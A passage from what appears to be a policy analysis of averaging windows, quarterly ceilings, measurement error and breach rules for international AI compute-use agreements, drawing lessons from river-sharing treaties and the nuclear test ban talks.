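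The Interior Department then adopted its own plan on August 21. The plan allows annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet and cuts to the lower states of up to 3 million. Interior expects to issue detailed guidelines every two years until 2036. For 2027 and 2028, the lower states must reduce their use from 7.5 to 6.25 million acre-feet a year, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. Arizona loses 27 percent of its usual allocation, Nevada 17 percent and California 10 percent. The upper states face no mandatory cuts.

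Nevada sued three days later, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. Nevada wants the court to strike down both the ten-year framework and the two-year guidelines, while Arizona would keep the guidelines because they give it some short-term certainty, according to KSUT's *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit* (2026). Utah's commissioner said in October that the states' negotiators had exchanged drafts but had not met for months, according to FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?*.

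The lawsuit mainly concerns how Interior made its plan and whether it studied the harm properly, so it may not settle what the upper states owe. Settling that would probably take a separate Supreme Court case between states. Arizona's 1952 suit against California took 11 years to reach a ruling. A case that long would outlast a ten-year window, and the gauges would add a new total every October while earlier totals were still in dispute.

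Under the federal plan, Reclamation holds water back in Lake Powell to protect the dam and its power plant. Each acre-foot it holds back lowers the total at Lee Ferry, so the upper states could fall below the limit without using any more water.

### Stored credits in Lake Mead

Users in the lower states can save water for later years through a program called Intentionally Created Surplus. For example, a city might pay farmers to leave fields unplanted, or a water district might line a leaking canal. The saved water stays in Lake Mead, and Reclamation records a credit that the city or district can draw on. Before the 2007 guidelines created the program, a user that took less than its share could lose the rest to another user, so it had little reason to save.

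The program limits how much water users can save and when they can withdraw it. The 2007 rules let the three states together create up to 625,000 acre-feet of these credits a year and hold up to 2.1 million. A 2019 agreement raised the limit on holdings to 2.7 million and made a one-time 10 percent deduction the general rule, so a user that saves 100,000 acre-feet can later take out 90,000. Users generally can't withdraw credits when the lake is very low. The new federal framework allows up to 3 million acre-feet of conserved water in Lake Mead, and the guidelines for 2027 and 2028 continue the program with some changes.

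The limit on withdrawals is necessary because users are likely to want their water in the same drought. If they could withdraw 2.7 million acre-feet in one dry year, the lake would fall fastest when it was already lowest. The credits also don't affect the count at Lee Ferry, because they change when the lower states use their water, not how much the upper states send them.

A compute-use agreement could use the same cap and deduction. But since chip-hours can't be stored, a credit would only be permission to train more in a later year, when better chips and algorithms might make each hour produce more.

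### Five years on the Rio Grande

The same 1944 treaty that gives Mexico water from the Colorado gives the United States water from the Rio Grande, where the river forms the border with Texas. The United States gets a third of the flow that reaches the river from six Mexican tributaries. That third must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year over a five-year cycle, or 1.75 million in total. The International Boundary and Water Commission, which has a section from each country, keeps the accounts.

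This is a fixed window, and the treaty doesn't require equal deliveries each year. Suppose Mexico delivers 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and 300,000 acre-feet in the first four years. It has broken no rule, but it owes a million acre-feet in the fifth. Officials have an incentive to wait, because a tropical storm might fill the tributaries and spare them from taking water from their own farmers. If the storm doesn't come, the amount due may be more than Mexico can deliver.

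The cycle that ended in October 2020 came close to this. In September, farmers in the state of Chihuahua occupied a dam to stop the government from sending water north. Three days before the deadline, the two countries agreed that Mexico would cover the remainder by transferring ownership of water it already held in the shared border reservoirs. Mexico therefore met its total partly without sending more water down the tributaries.

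The next cycle closed in October 2025 with a shortfall of about 865,000 acre-feet, almost half of what Mexico owed. The treaty lets Mexico make up a deficit in the following cycle if the cause was "extraordinary drought", a term it doesn't define. It also cancels all debts if the American share of the main border reservoirs fills up, much as a spill does under the Rio Grande Compact. Unless that happens, Mexico has to deliver over 2.6 million acre-feet by October 2030, or about 523,000 a year, compared with an average of about 177,000 a year in the cycle that ended in 2025.

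Texas farmers needed the water each season, so they had lost crops well before the cycle closed, and the state's last sugar mill shut in 2024 for lack of water. In December 2025, after President Trump threatened Mexico with a new tariff, Mexico agreed to release 202,000 acre-feet. In February 2026 the two governments announced that Mexico would deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet each year of the current cycle and repay the old debt under a separate plan.

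The parties kept the five-year total but added a yearly minimum. This is sensible because it reveals a shortfall after one year instead of five. It also removes much of the cycle's flexibility, since Mexico can no longer deliver little in a dry year and catch up later. It is uncertain whether Mexico can meet the minimum in a severe drought, and the tariff threat probably did more to get water delivered in 2025 than anything in the treaty.

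### Ten days on the Ganges

India and Bangladesh measure the flow of the Ganges in cubic feet per second (cusecs) at the Farakka Barrage, a dam in India about 20 kilometers upstream of the border. India built the dam to divert water toward the port of Kolkata and keep silt out of the port's channel. Under a 1996 treaty, the two countries divide the flow separately for each ten-day period from January 1 to May 31, when the river is low.

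| Flow at Farakka (cusecs) | Rule | Example | Bangladesh | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or less | Equal halves | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 70,000 to 75,000 | Bangladesh gets 35,000 | 72,000 | 35,000 | 37,000 |
| 75,000 or more | India gets 40,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 |

A special rule applies from March 11 to May 10, the driest part of the season. It divides these two months into six ten-day periods, and the countries take turns receiving a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs. If the flow is 55,000, the country whose turn it is gets 35,000 and the other gets 20,000. If the flow drops below 50,000, the governments must consult immediately. Scroll.in's *Ganga Water Treaty* points out that the treaty requires only talks in that case and guarantees no minimum.

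According to Deb, in *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry*, a joint committee with equal numbers from each side has observers who record the flow every day at Farakka and at Hardinge Bridge in Bangladesh. The second station lets Bangladesh check that the water released at Farakka arrives. The stations are like two electricity meters in series, except that some water can enter or leave the river between them.

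The short window suits the purpose because a farmer who needs water in March gains nothing from a surplus in August, and because neither country can build up a large water debt. The formula also adjusts to the river's flow, since it mostly divides whatever arrives instead of promising a fixed amount. But neither country can save an unused share or make up for a bad period later in the season.

The economist Nilanjan Ghosh said in National Herald's *A river that binds and divides two neighbours* that both sides had kept the treaty "to a tee", but many in Bangladesh complain of severe shortages and say the treaty is biased toward India. Both can be right, because the treaty divides only the water that reaches Farakka. If users farther upstream in India take more, both countries can follow the formula exactly while Bangladesh gets less water. The treaty's schedule of expected shares also relies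 on flows from 1949 to 1988, which may no longer be a good guide to current flows.

The treaty expires on December 12, 2026, and doesn't renew automatically. The joint committee met in Dhaka in late November, but the Indian delegation had no mandate to discuss renewal, according to Outlook India's *The Uncertain Future Of India-Bangladesh Water Sharing Treaty*. The article's unnamed sources believe India wants the treaty to lapse. Renewal talks had not begun by December 4, according to ETV Bharat's *Ganga Water Treaty Renewal* (2026), and it was unclear whether the countries would agree on an interim arrangement before the next sharing season begins on January 1.

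Bangladesh's earlier water-sharing arrangements lapsed in the late 1980s, and at least three rivers almost dried up in the years without a treaty, an environmental campaigner told AFP in Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh presses India for new deal before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026). A compute-use agreement with an end date should therefore keep its last limits and meters in force until the parties replace them, so that a party that would do better without a limit can't escape it by waiting for the agreement to expire.

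### How the windows compare

| | Colorado River Compact | US–Mexico treaty, Rio Grande | Ganges treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Sum of two gauges just above Lee Ferry | Flow from six Mexican tributaries | Farakka, with a second station at Hardinge Bridge |
| Window | Ten years, rolling | Five years, fixed | Ten days, January to May |
| Amount | At least 75 million acre-feet | At least 1.75 million acre-feet | A share of the actual flow |
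| Carry-over | Surplus years count until they leave the window | Drought debts move to the next cycle, and full reservoirs cancel them | None |
| Outcome | Total near the disputed tripwire, with related lawsuits under way | Almost half undelivered in 2025, then a new yearly minimum | Formula largely followed, but no renewal by December 4, 2026 |

The Colorado's long window worked for decades largely because Reclamation could correct a low total with water stored in Lake Powell, just upstream of the gauge. Mexico had much less water in reserve when its cycle ended. Developer A has no reserve, so it could make up for an overrun only by training less afterward, and it may not want to do that if a competitor is about to release a better model.

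The Colorado's rolling window also gives more warning. Anyone could see in 2019 that a run of years with releases of 9 million acre-feet would start to drop out of the total in the mid-2020s, and that lower releases would then reduce it. The states had years to prepare but reached no agreement, so early warning helps only if someone is required to act on it.

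## Setting the averaging window

No published proposal for limiting AI compute appears to use a rolling average like the Colorado's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. These thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model, the compute used in its later training, or the processing speed of the hardware, but not to anyone's total use over a period. The closest match is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, where Barnett (2025) considers a fixed window of a single period, with a budget for each developer or researcher of, say, 10²¹ FLOP a month. The budget would reset at regular intervals, or after an audit confirmed that nobody had used it for prohibited work.

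Other proposals budget compute without averaging it. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests tradable permits under a cap on the compute for high-stakes training "within a given period", but doesn't say how long the period should be. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give companies yearly inference allowances and let them save unused ones for later years. They mention a two-year rolling average, which the EU's carbon market uses to measure companies' output, but they would use it to help set a company's allowance, not to check whether the company had kept to it.

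*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes chips that count down a licensed number of clock cycles and then need a new license. An idle chip keeps its unused cycles, so the scheme tracks a running balance and has no averaging window. The rules below are therefore derived from arithmetic rather than from a published scheme for AI.

### The rolling rule

Under a rolling rule, use in the last n periods may not exceed n times the average limit. If u is the use in one quarter, t is the latest quarter and L is the average limit, then:

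uₜ + uₜ₋₁ + … + uₜ₋ₙ₊₁ ≤ n × L

For Developer A, n is 4 and L is 40 million chip-hours, so the limit for the window is 160 million. In the next quarter, Developer A can use at most 60 million chip-hours or 160 million minus its use in the last three quarters, whichever is less.

The main benefit is room for an uneven training schedule. The table shows one possible schedule under these limits, in millions of chip-hours.

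| Quarter | Covered training | Last four quarters | Most allowed next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | – |
| 2 | 25 | – | – |
| 3 | 60 | – | 55 |
| 4 | 55 | 160 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 160 | 25 |
| 6 | 25 | 160 | 60 |
| 7 | 60 | 160 | 55 |

A flat cap of 40 million a quarter would allow the same yearly total but would forbid the large run in the third and fourth quarters. The rolling rule still restricts when the next large run can start. Once a developer has used its full 160 million, its use in each new quarter can't exceed its use in the quarter that drops out of the window, so the schedule repeats every year. To start its second large run in the fifth quarter, this developer would have to save hours beforehand. For example, if it used 30 million instead of 55 million in the fourth quarter, it could use up to 45 million in the fifth.

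### Random error and bias

Averaging also reduces random error. Suppose the verifier's figure for covered training is typically off by 5 percent each quarter, and the error in one quarter has nothing to do with the error in the next. In a quarter of 40 million chip-hours, the typical error is 2 million. Some quarters come out too high and others too low, so over four quarters the typical error grows only to √4 × 2 million, or 4 million, which is 2.5 percent of the total. For equal quarters:

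percentage error in the total = percentage error in one quarter ÷ √n

A constant error doesn't shrink this way. If the verifier always undercounts by 3 percent, it misses 1.2 million chip-hours every quarter and 4.8 million over four quarters, which is still 3 percent of the total.

| Window | Random error, 5 percent in each quarter | Constant bias of 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 5 percent | 3 percent |
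| 4 quarters | 2.5 percent | 3 percent |
| 8 quarters | 1.8 percent | 3 percent |
| 20 quarters | 1.1 percent | 3 percent |

With a four-quarter window, the bias is already the larger of the two errors. Lengthening the window to five years would improve accuracy only a little, and better calibration would improve it more.

The reduction to 2.5 percent is also a best case. If a developer used 60, 60, 40 and 0 million chip-hours, the typical error in the total would be about 2.9 percent, because only three quarters contribute errors that can cancel. If the same auditors and software made similar mistakes every quarter, and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error would be about 4 percent. Errors about dates are easier to deal with, because assigning a job to the wrong quarter doesn't change the four-quarter total as long as both quarters are in the window.

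Cheating creates bias, because a developer that deliberately mislabels its work will understate its training every time. Under a limit in FLOP, an honest developer that leaves out recomputation also creates bias. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP actually used 1.5 × 10²⁵. If every declaration had this error, an average over ten years would be as wrong as a single reading.

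### A ceiling for each quarter

The drawback of averaging is that it allows bursts. Under the annual limit alone, Developer A could run all its chips on training for a whole quarter, using 131.4 million chip-hours and performing about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. That would leave 28.6 million chip-hours for the next three quarters, but the other parties might care more about the model it had just trained. The quarterly ceiling of 60 million chip-hours limits the burst to about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

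A longer window makes a ceiling more important. If Developer A had a limit of 320 million over eight quarters and no ceiling, it could train on every chip for more than seven months before reaching that limit.

The ceiling has to be between the average limit and the developer's capacity. At 40 million a quarter, it would remove all the flexibility of averaging, and above 131.4 million it would have no effect. At 60 million, Developer A can train at its maximum permitted rate for eight months and then has to stop for four.

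A ceiling for each calendar quarter leaves a smaller version of the same problem. With all its chips running, Developer A could use 60 million chip-hours in the last 42 days of one quarter and another 60 million in the first 42 days of the next. That would be 120 million chip-hours, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 12 weeks. The verifier could rule this out by using the operators' daily records to apply the ceiling to any 13 consecutive weeks instead.

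### Two budgets at the turn of the year

The parties could instead give Developer A a fresh budget of 160 million chip-hours each calendar year. This is practical because companies already plan and report by the year, and because a dispute about one quarter affects only one annual total, rather than four under a rolling rule.

Calendar-year budgets have a weakness at the boundary between years. Without a quarterly ceiling, Developer A could use 131.4 million chip-hours from October to December and another 131.4 million from January to March. Each amount fits within its year's budget, but together they come to 262.8 million in six months. A rolling four-quarter window rules this out because both quarters count toward the same total.

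Even with a ceiling of 60 million, calendar-year budgets would allow too much. Developer A could use 40 million in the first half of one year, 60 million in each of the next four quarters, and 40 million in the second half of the second year. Each year's total would be 160 million, but the middle four quarters would total 240 million, 50% more than the rolling rule allows.

If budgets reset each calendar year, a developer could also get a new budget by delaying a run slightly. Anthropic, for example, postponed its pretraining run from November to January, which under such a rule would have moved the whole run into the next year's budget. A rolling window has no reset date to wait for.

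Letting developers bank unused allowances would weaken either kind of window. Under a banking rule like Bornstein and Bedi's, a developer that used 100 million chip-hours in each of two years could use 280 million in the third. That may be acceptable for their goal of making AI more efficient and reducing emissions, but it would defeat an agreement meant to prevent sudden advances. A rolling rule already lets a developer carry unused hours forward for up to three quarters before they expire.

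### Why rivers need longer windows

River compacts often average over several years because rainfall varies by chance, and a short window would often punish a state for the weather. Suppose a river's yearly flow has a standard deviation of 30 percent, and an upstream state with no reservoir promises to deliver 80 percent of the average flow. If yearly flows are independent and normally distributed, the state will be unable to deliver that much in about one year in four. Over ten years, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 9.5 percent, and the chance of falling short drops to under 2 percent. In reality, dry years tend to come together, so averaging helps less than in this example, but the reason for it still holds.

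A developer decides how much it trains, whereas an upstream state can't end a drought. If Developer A has used 150 million chip-hours in three quarters, it can keep its next quarter under 10 million by starting fewer jobs. Chance can still affect its total. If a fault ruined two weeks of training on 20,000 chips, repeating the work would take 6.7 million chip-hours. But a developer can keep that much in reserve, which burdens the other parties much less than a window of several years would.

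Most of the variation in compute use that an averaging window has to accommodate is planned. Large training runs come at intervals, with smaller experiments between them, and the window needs to be only about as long as one cycle of large and small runs.

### The delay before a breach shows

An increase in pace also takes longer to detect with a longer window. Suppose a developer with the same average limit as Developer A has used 30 million chip-hours a quarter for years, then permanently increases its use to 50 million, 25 percent above that limit. At first, the hours it left unused in earlier quarters offset the increase.

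| Window | Limit for the window (million chip-hours) | When the total first exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 40 | 1st quarter at the new pace |
| 4 quarters | 160 | 3rd quarter |
| 8 quarters | 320 | 5th quarter |
| 20 quarters | 800 | 11th quarter |

With a five-year window, the developer could train at the faster pace for two and a half years without breaking the rule. The verifier would see the change in the quarterly figures long before then, but it would have no breach to report.

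How much delay the parties can accept depends on how quickly a cheater could benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals in which the follower, six months behind, secretly resumes development. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and only 5.7 after two years, because the model assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months even while nobody uses it to advance capabilities. A check that takes ten months is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

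Gan also calculates that a 32 percent chance of detection within the follower's 12 months is enough to deter cheating at the start of the agreement, since a caught cheater loses the benefits of cooperation and ends up in a race. To keep the same chance of detection after two years, the verifier has to monitor about twice as intensively, and by then monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the model, voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These durations depend on Gan's assumed payoffs, and the model concerns a full pause instead of a limit like Developer A's. Cheating probably also becomes harder to deter under other compute limits, because growing fleets let a violator do more in the same time.

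The parties can detect a breach sooner by taking readings more often, without shortening the averaging window or changing the annual limit. If the verifier totals use every quarter and needs six weeks to check the records, a breach on the first day of a quarter could take four and a half months to confirm. On Gan's figures, that would leave more than seven months to respond if the breach came at the start of a pause, about four months if it came a year in, and just over one month if it came two years in. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start of the pause, before the verifier had finished. Monthly totals checked within two weeks would cut the delay to a month and a half, and a disclosure every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, could cut it further.

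### How a constant limit loosens

A fixed number of chip-hours produces more capability each year. Converting all chips to H100-equivalents mostly corrects for faster chips, but not for better algorithms. Barnett cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of about 3 each year. After one year at that rate, Developer A could achieve with its 160 million chip-hours what takes 480 million today. After two years, it could achieve what takes 1.44 billion today.

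The estimate is uncertain, and what an annual limit is worth depends heavily on the true rate. The table compares the same limit at three assumed rates, and the middle one is the estimate Barnett cites.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit doubles in value every | Worth after one year | Worth after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 240 million | 360 million |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 480 million | 1.44 billion |
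| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.6 billion | 16 billion |

The gains may also come in jumps. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1's additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet o1 did much better on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. A compute limit could become much less effective within months of a discovery like this.

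A compute limit might slow such discoveries, because researchers need compute to make them, but a limit as generous as Developer A's seems unlikely to slow algorithmic progress by much. Barnett looked at 36 improvements to pretraining used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or on a cluster of eight H100s. The compute used for the more demanding experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median such improvement would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Developer A's annual limit would cover about 230 of those. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the compute needed is higher, but researchers who were short of compute would also use it more carefully.

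MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that training compute tracks capability reasonably well, especially when an agreement also restricts research on algorithms. Without such restrictions, the parties would have to lower the limit over time. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes letting the largest permitted model grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) each year, which is a factor of about 1.6. Under this proposal, if a new method cut the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the training compute of any model using the method would be multiplied by that factor before being counted against the limit.

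If efficiency improves threefold a year, that schedule would reduce Developer A's annual limit from 160 million chip-hours to about 85 million after one year and 45 million after two. To stop effective compute from growing at all, the parties would have to cut the limit by 24 percent every quarter. Such cuts would be far too severe if efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, so the parties would do better to agree on a modest reduction schedule and revise it as evidence comes in.

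A constant limit allows more capable models over time, and it also becomes harder to verify as a developer's capacity grows. If Developer A's fleet doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes, its capacity would reach 8.4 billion chip-hours a year after two years, and the limit would have fallen from about 30 percent of capacity to less than 2 percent. Mislabeling 1 percent of capacity would then hide 84 million chip-hours a year, over half the limit. The AI Futures Project also warns that if an international agreement collapsed, developers could immediately redirect to capabilities work all the compute that the agreement had reserved for other uses, and progress might be very fast.

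Efficiency gains are another reason to keep windows short. If efficiency triples each year, a chip-hour in the last quarter of a four-quarter window yields about 2.3 times as much effective compute as one in the first. In a five-year window the ratio would be about 185, so a developer could gain far more by saving most of its allowance for the end. The ceiling limits how much Developer A can gain by waiting. If it used nothing in the first quarter and then 40, 60 and 60 million chip-hours, it would get about 16 percent more effective compute than from an even schedule. Without the ceiling, waiting until the second half of the year could raise that gain to 38 percent.

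### Starting, changing and missing quarters

In the first three quarters of an agreement, the verifier doesn't yet have four readings to add up. It would be safer to count each quarter before the start as 40 million chip-hours than to follow the simplest rule and count it as zero. Developer A could then use up to 40 million in the first quarter, 80 million in the first two together and 120 million in the first three, so it could exceed 40 million in a quarter only after using less in an earlier one. If the earlier quarters counted as zero, Developer A could use 60, 60 and 40 million in its first nine months and withdraw from the agreement before the quiet quarter that was meant to balance them.

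Neither rule covers what a developer does before the agreement takes effect. The AI Futures Project notes that companies facing a pause might generate training data in advance. Developer A could do this on all its chips in the months before the start, then use its counted hours only to train on that data. The parties should keep the period between signing and starting short. They could also have the verifier begin reading the meters at signing, so that it would at least see a rush in compute use.

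When the limit changes, each quarter should keep the limit that applied at the time. The limit for a window is then the sum of its four quarterly limits. If the average limit fell from 40 million to 30 million a quarter, the window's limit would fall over four quarters from 160 million to 150, 140, 130 and then 120 million. If the new total applied immediately, a developer that had used its full 160 million would be in breach for training that was allowed when it took place.

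Even the gradual rule can put a developer over the limit when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose Developer A had used 60, 60 and 40 million chip-hours in the three quarters before the change. If the first new limit were 150 million, it would already be 10 million over, even if it trained nothing in the new quarter. The parties should therefore announce a reduction at least three quarters ahead. If a sudden discovery made them want to act faster, they could lower the quarterly ceiling immediately, because the ceiling applies only to training that hasn't happened yet.

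The agreement needs a rule for missing quarters because a developer might otherwise benefit from losing its records. Suppose a developer used 40, 40, 60 and 40 million chip-hours in four quarters, a total of 180 million, but the readings for the third quarter were lost. If the verifier averaged the other three, the result would be exactly 40 million and the developer would pass. Replacing the lost quarter with an older one would be just as bad, since the developer might have used less compute in that quarter.

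The missing quarter should stay in the window, and the verifier should fill it with the highest use that the remaining evidence allows. With no evidence, that figure would be Developer A's full capacity of 131.4 million, in line with the rule for failed meters. Electricity bills and the operators' logs would usually support a lower figure. If something outside anyone's control, such as a flood, destroyed the records, the parties might agree to use the ceiling of 60 million.

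### Choosing a window

The parties should settle the average limit first, then decide on the largest training run they are willing to allow and how much other covered training the developer needs to do alongside it. The shortest window that can hold the run is:

quarters needed = chip-hours for the run ÷ (average limit − other covered training per quarter)

To estimate the size of the run, they could start with Heim and colleagues' estimate that 10²⁶ operations take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. That comes to 129.6 million chip-hours, but at 34 percent of the H100's peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 82 million should be enough. Suppose Developer A also needs 15 million chip-hours a quarter for experiments and smaller runs. That leaves 25 million of its quarterly allowance for the large run, which would then take 3.3 quarters and fit into a four-quarter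 window.

If the run took 129.6 million chip-hours, it would need a six-quarter window. The parties could lengthen the window, but chip-hours in its last quarter would be worth almost four times as much as those in its first, assuming efficiency triples each year. They could instead keep four quarters and expect Developer A to cut its other covered training to 7.6 million chip-hours a quarter during that year. Keeping four quarters would usually be better, because a longer window would apply to all of Developer A's training, while the large run might happen only once.

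The next step is to set the ceiling, which determines how quickly the developer can finish the run. With a ceiling of 60 million chip-hours a quarter, and 15 million of those going to other work, a run of 82 million chip-hours would take about five and a half months. Each 10 million added to the ceiling would shorten the run but increase the largest possible burst by about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the parties can't agree on a ceiling, they probably disagree about how large a burst is dangerous, and they should discuss that directly.

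The interval between readings is a separate choice, based on how long the parties need to respond to a breach. The interval, the time it takes to check the records, and the response time can't add up to more than the time a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage. If fleets keep growing, the interval will have to shrink.

Before signing, each side should have someone look for the schedule that gets the most training out of the draft rules in the shortest time. This person should try bursts on either side of every boundary, delays until the end of the window, a rush before the start and a withdrawal after a busy quarter. A spreadsheet is enough, and it would have exposed the 262.8 million chip-hours at the turn of the year. The parties should also try schedules that an honest developer might want, including a large run that fails halfway and has to restart, so that ordinary bad luck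 doesn't leave the developer with an overrun to make up for.

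## Judging a breach and settling an overrun

Suppose Developer A's agreement has been in force for two years. The table shows the developer's covered training in each quarter and the most the limits allowed, both in millions of chip-hours. The totals for the first three quarters count each quarter before the agreement began as 40 million chip-hours.

| Quarter | Covered training | Most allowed | Last four quarters |
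|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 155 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 145 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 | 160 |
| 4 | 38 | 40 | 158 |
| 5 | 40 | 37 | **163** |
| 6 | 28 | 27 | **161** |
| 7 | 36 | 54 | 142 |
| 8 | 42 | 56 | 146 |

No quarter passes the 60 million ceiling. Both calendar years stay under 160 million, at 158 million and 146 million, so there would be no breach under yearly budgets. The rolling total exceeds the limit twice because the large run in the third quarter stays in the window until the end of the sixth quarter.

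These two overruns overlap. If Developer A had stopped at 37 million in the fifth quarter, its total for the sixth would have been 158 million. The agreement should therefore count only the larger excess, 3 million chip-hours, against it. Adding the two would count some of the same hours twice.

The table leaves out the 8 million chip-hours that nobody could account for in the fifth quarter. If they count as covered training, the total rises to 171 million in the fifth quarter and 169 million in the sixth.

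### Who has to prove what

Suppose the verifier's totals are accurate to within 3 percent. A reading of 163 million then means that Developer A used between 158.1 and 167.9 million chip-hours, so it may or may not have exceeded the limit of 160 million. If the parties require proof of a breach, the reading has to be above about 165 million (160 ÷ 0.97), so that the whole range is over the limit. If they instead require Developer A to show that it complied, the reading has to be below about 155 million (160 ÷ 1.03).

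| Quarter | Reading | Possible range | If the verifier must prove a breach | If Developer A must show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 158 | 153.3 to 162.7 | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 163 | 158.1 to 167.9 | Passes | Fails |
| 6 | 161 | 156.2 to 165.8 | Passes | Fails |
| 7 | 142 | 137.7 to 146.3 | Passes | Passes |
| 8 | 146 | 141.6 to 150.4 | Passes | Passes |

Requiring proof of a breach favors the developer. If the meters read low, Developer A could use almost 170 million chip-hours without being found in breach. It would also benefit from less accurate meters, because an uncertainty of 6 percent would raise the reading needed to prove a breach to about 170 million.

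Requiring the developer to show compliance favors the other parties. Developer A would fail in the fourth quarter even though its reading was below the limit, and to be safe it would have to give up about 5 million chip-hours of its allowance. But it would have a reason to pay for better meters, since with an uncertainty of 6 percent it would have to give up about 9 million chip-hours.

As a compromise, the parties could use the best estimate to decide whether Developer A has to repay hours, and require proof before imposing anything harsher. If errors follow a normal distribution and the 3 percent is a 95 percent confidence range, the probability that Developer A exceeded the limit is about 89 percent for a reading of 163 million and about 66 percent for 161 million. This compromise is probably the most workable rule, because an honest company that uses its full allowance will sometimes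 get a reading slightly over the limit.

The developer should have to explain missing hours, because it can keep records of its own jobs even though it can't eliminate meter error. If Developer A can't explain the 8 million hours, its total of 171 million is a breach even under the rule that resolves meter error in its favor, since 3 percent less would still be about 166 million. The outcome in this case therefore depends more on who has to explain the gap than on who bears the meter error.

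The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts a much stronger burden on the operator. If the verifying body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about how chips are being used, the operator has to turn those chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off.

### Three inspections or seven

How much doubt to accept is a political choice, as the United States and the Soviet Union found when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the US wanted to inspect some suspicious sites. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviets responded to an American suggestion of 20 inspections a year by offering three. By February 1963 the US had reduced its demand to seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

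Suppose seismographs picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding the test, seven would have 14 percent and 20 would have 40 percent. Scientists can improve these odds by ruling out more earthquakes, but they can't calculate what chance of detection a government should accept. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

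The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. On July 15, 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* recounts. The American and British negotiators replied that they preferred a complete ban but would accept one without inspections that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The three governments agreed to that limited ban ten days later. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Soviets.

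Parties to a compute-use agreement could make a similar trade by limiting only what they can check without much intrusion, such as the number of chips at each site. The agreement would then not limit training itself, just as the 1963 treaty let both countries keep testing underground.

### Secrets that inspections expose

The Soviets objected to inspections partly because they suspected spying. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and strategy, argues that AI makes this problem worse. It considers an agreement under which the US and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

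Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them infer more from the same records, including old records they have kept. Better detection can therefore make a country less willing to admit inspectors. If the parties restrict what inspectors see, domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

Even Developer A's eight totals would show a competitor that the company did something large in the third quarter. The verifier could keep the totals private and publish only whether Developer A was within its limit.

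Confidential verification would go further by letting hardware prove a fact about its use without revealing the training process. A War on the Rocks article proposes that the parties separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

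Confidential verification also helps least when a reading is disputed. A "yes" or "no" is enough for the seventh quarter's 142 million, but at 163 million someone has to inspect the meters and job records. The parties should agree beforehand which records the verifier may open at each stage of a dispute, so that a small discrepancy doesn't expose all of them.

### From query to ruling

A disputed reading could go through the following stages. The times are suggestions and add up to eight weeks.

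| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Developer A and its operators explain or correct the figures | 1 week |
| Recount | A separate team recalculates the total from the raw meter data | 2 weeks |
| Inspection | Inspectors check chips, seals and job records where doubt remains | 2 weeks |
| Ruling | A neutral panel hears both sides and sets the official total | 3 weeks |
| Remedy | Developer A repays or accepts another penalty | From the day of the ruling |

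The query should settle many disputes. If Cloud One had reported the 24 million chip-hours that Developer A reserved in the fifth quarter instead of the 20 million it used, the rolling total would have been 167 million, high enough to prove a breach. A week of checking allocation logs would correct the total to 163 million.

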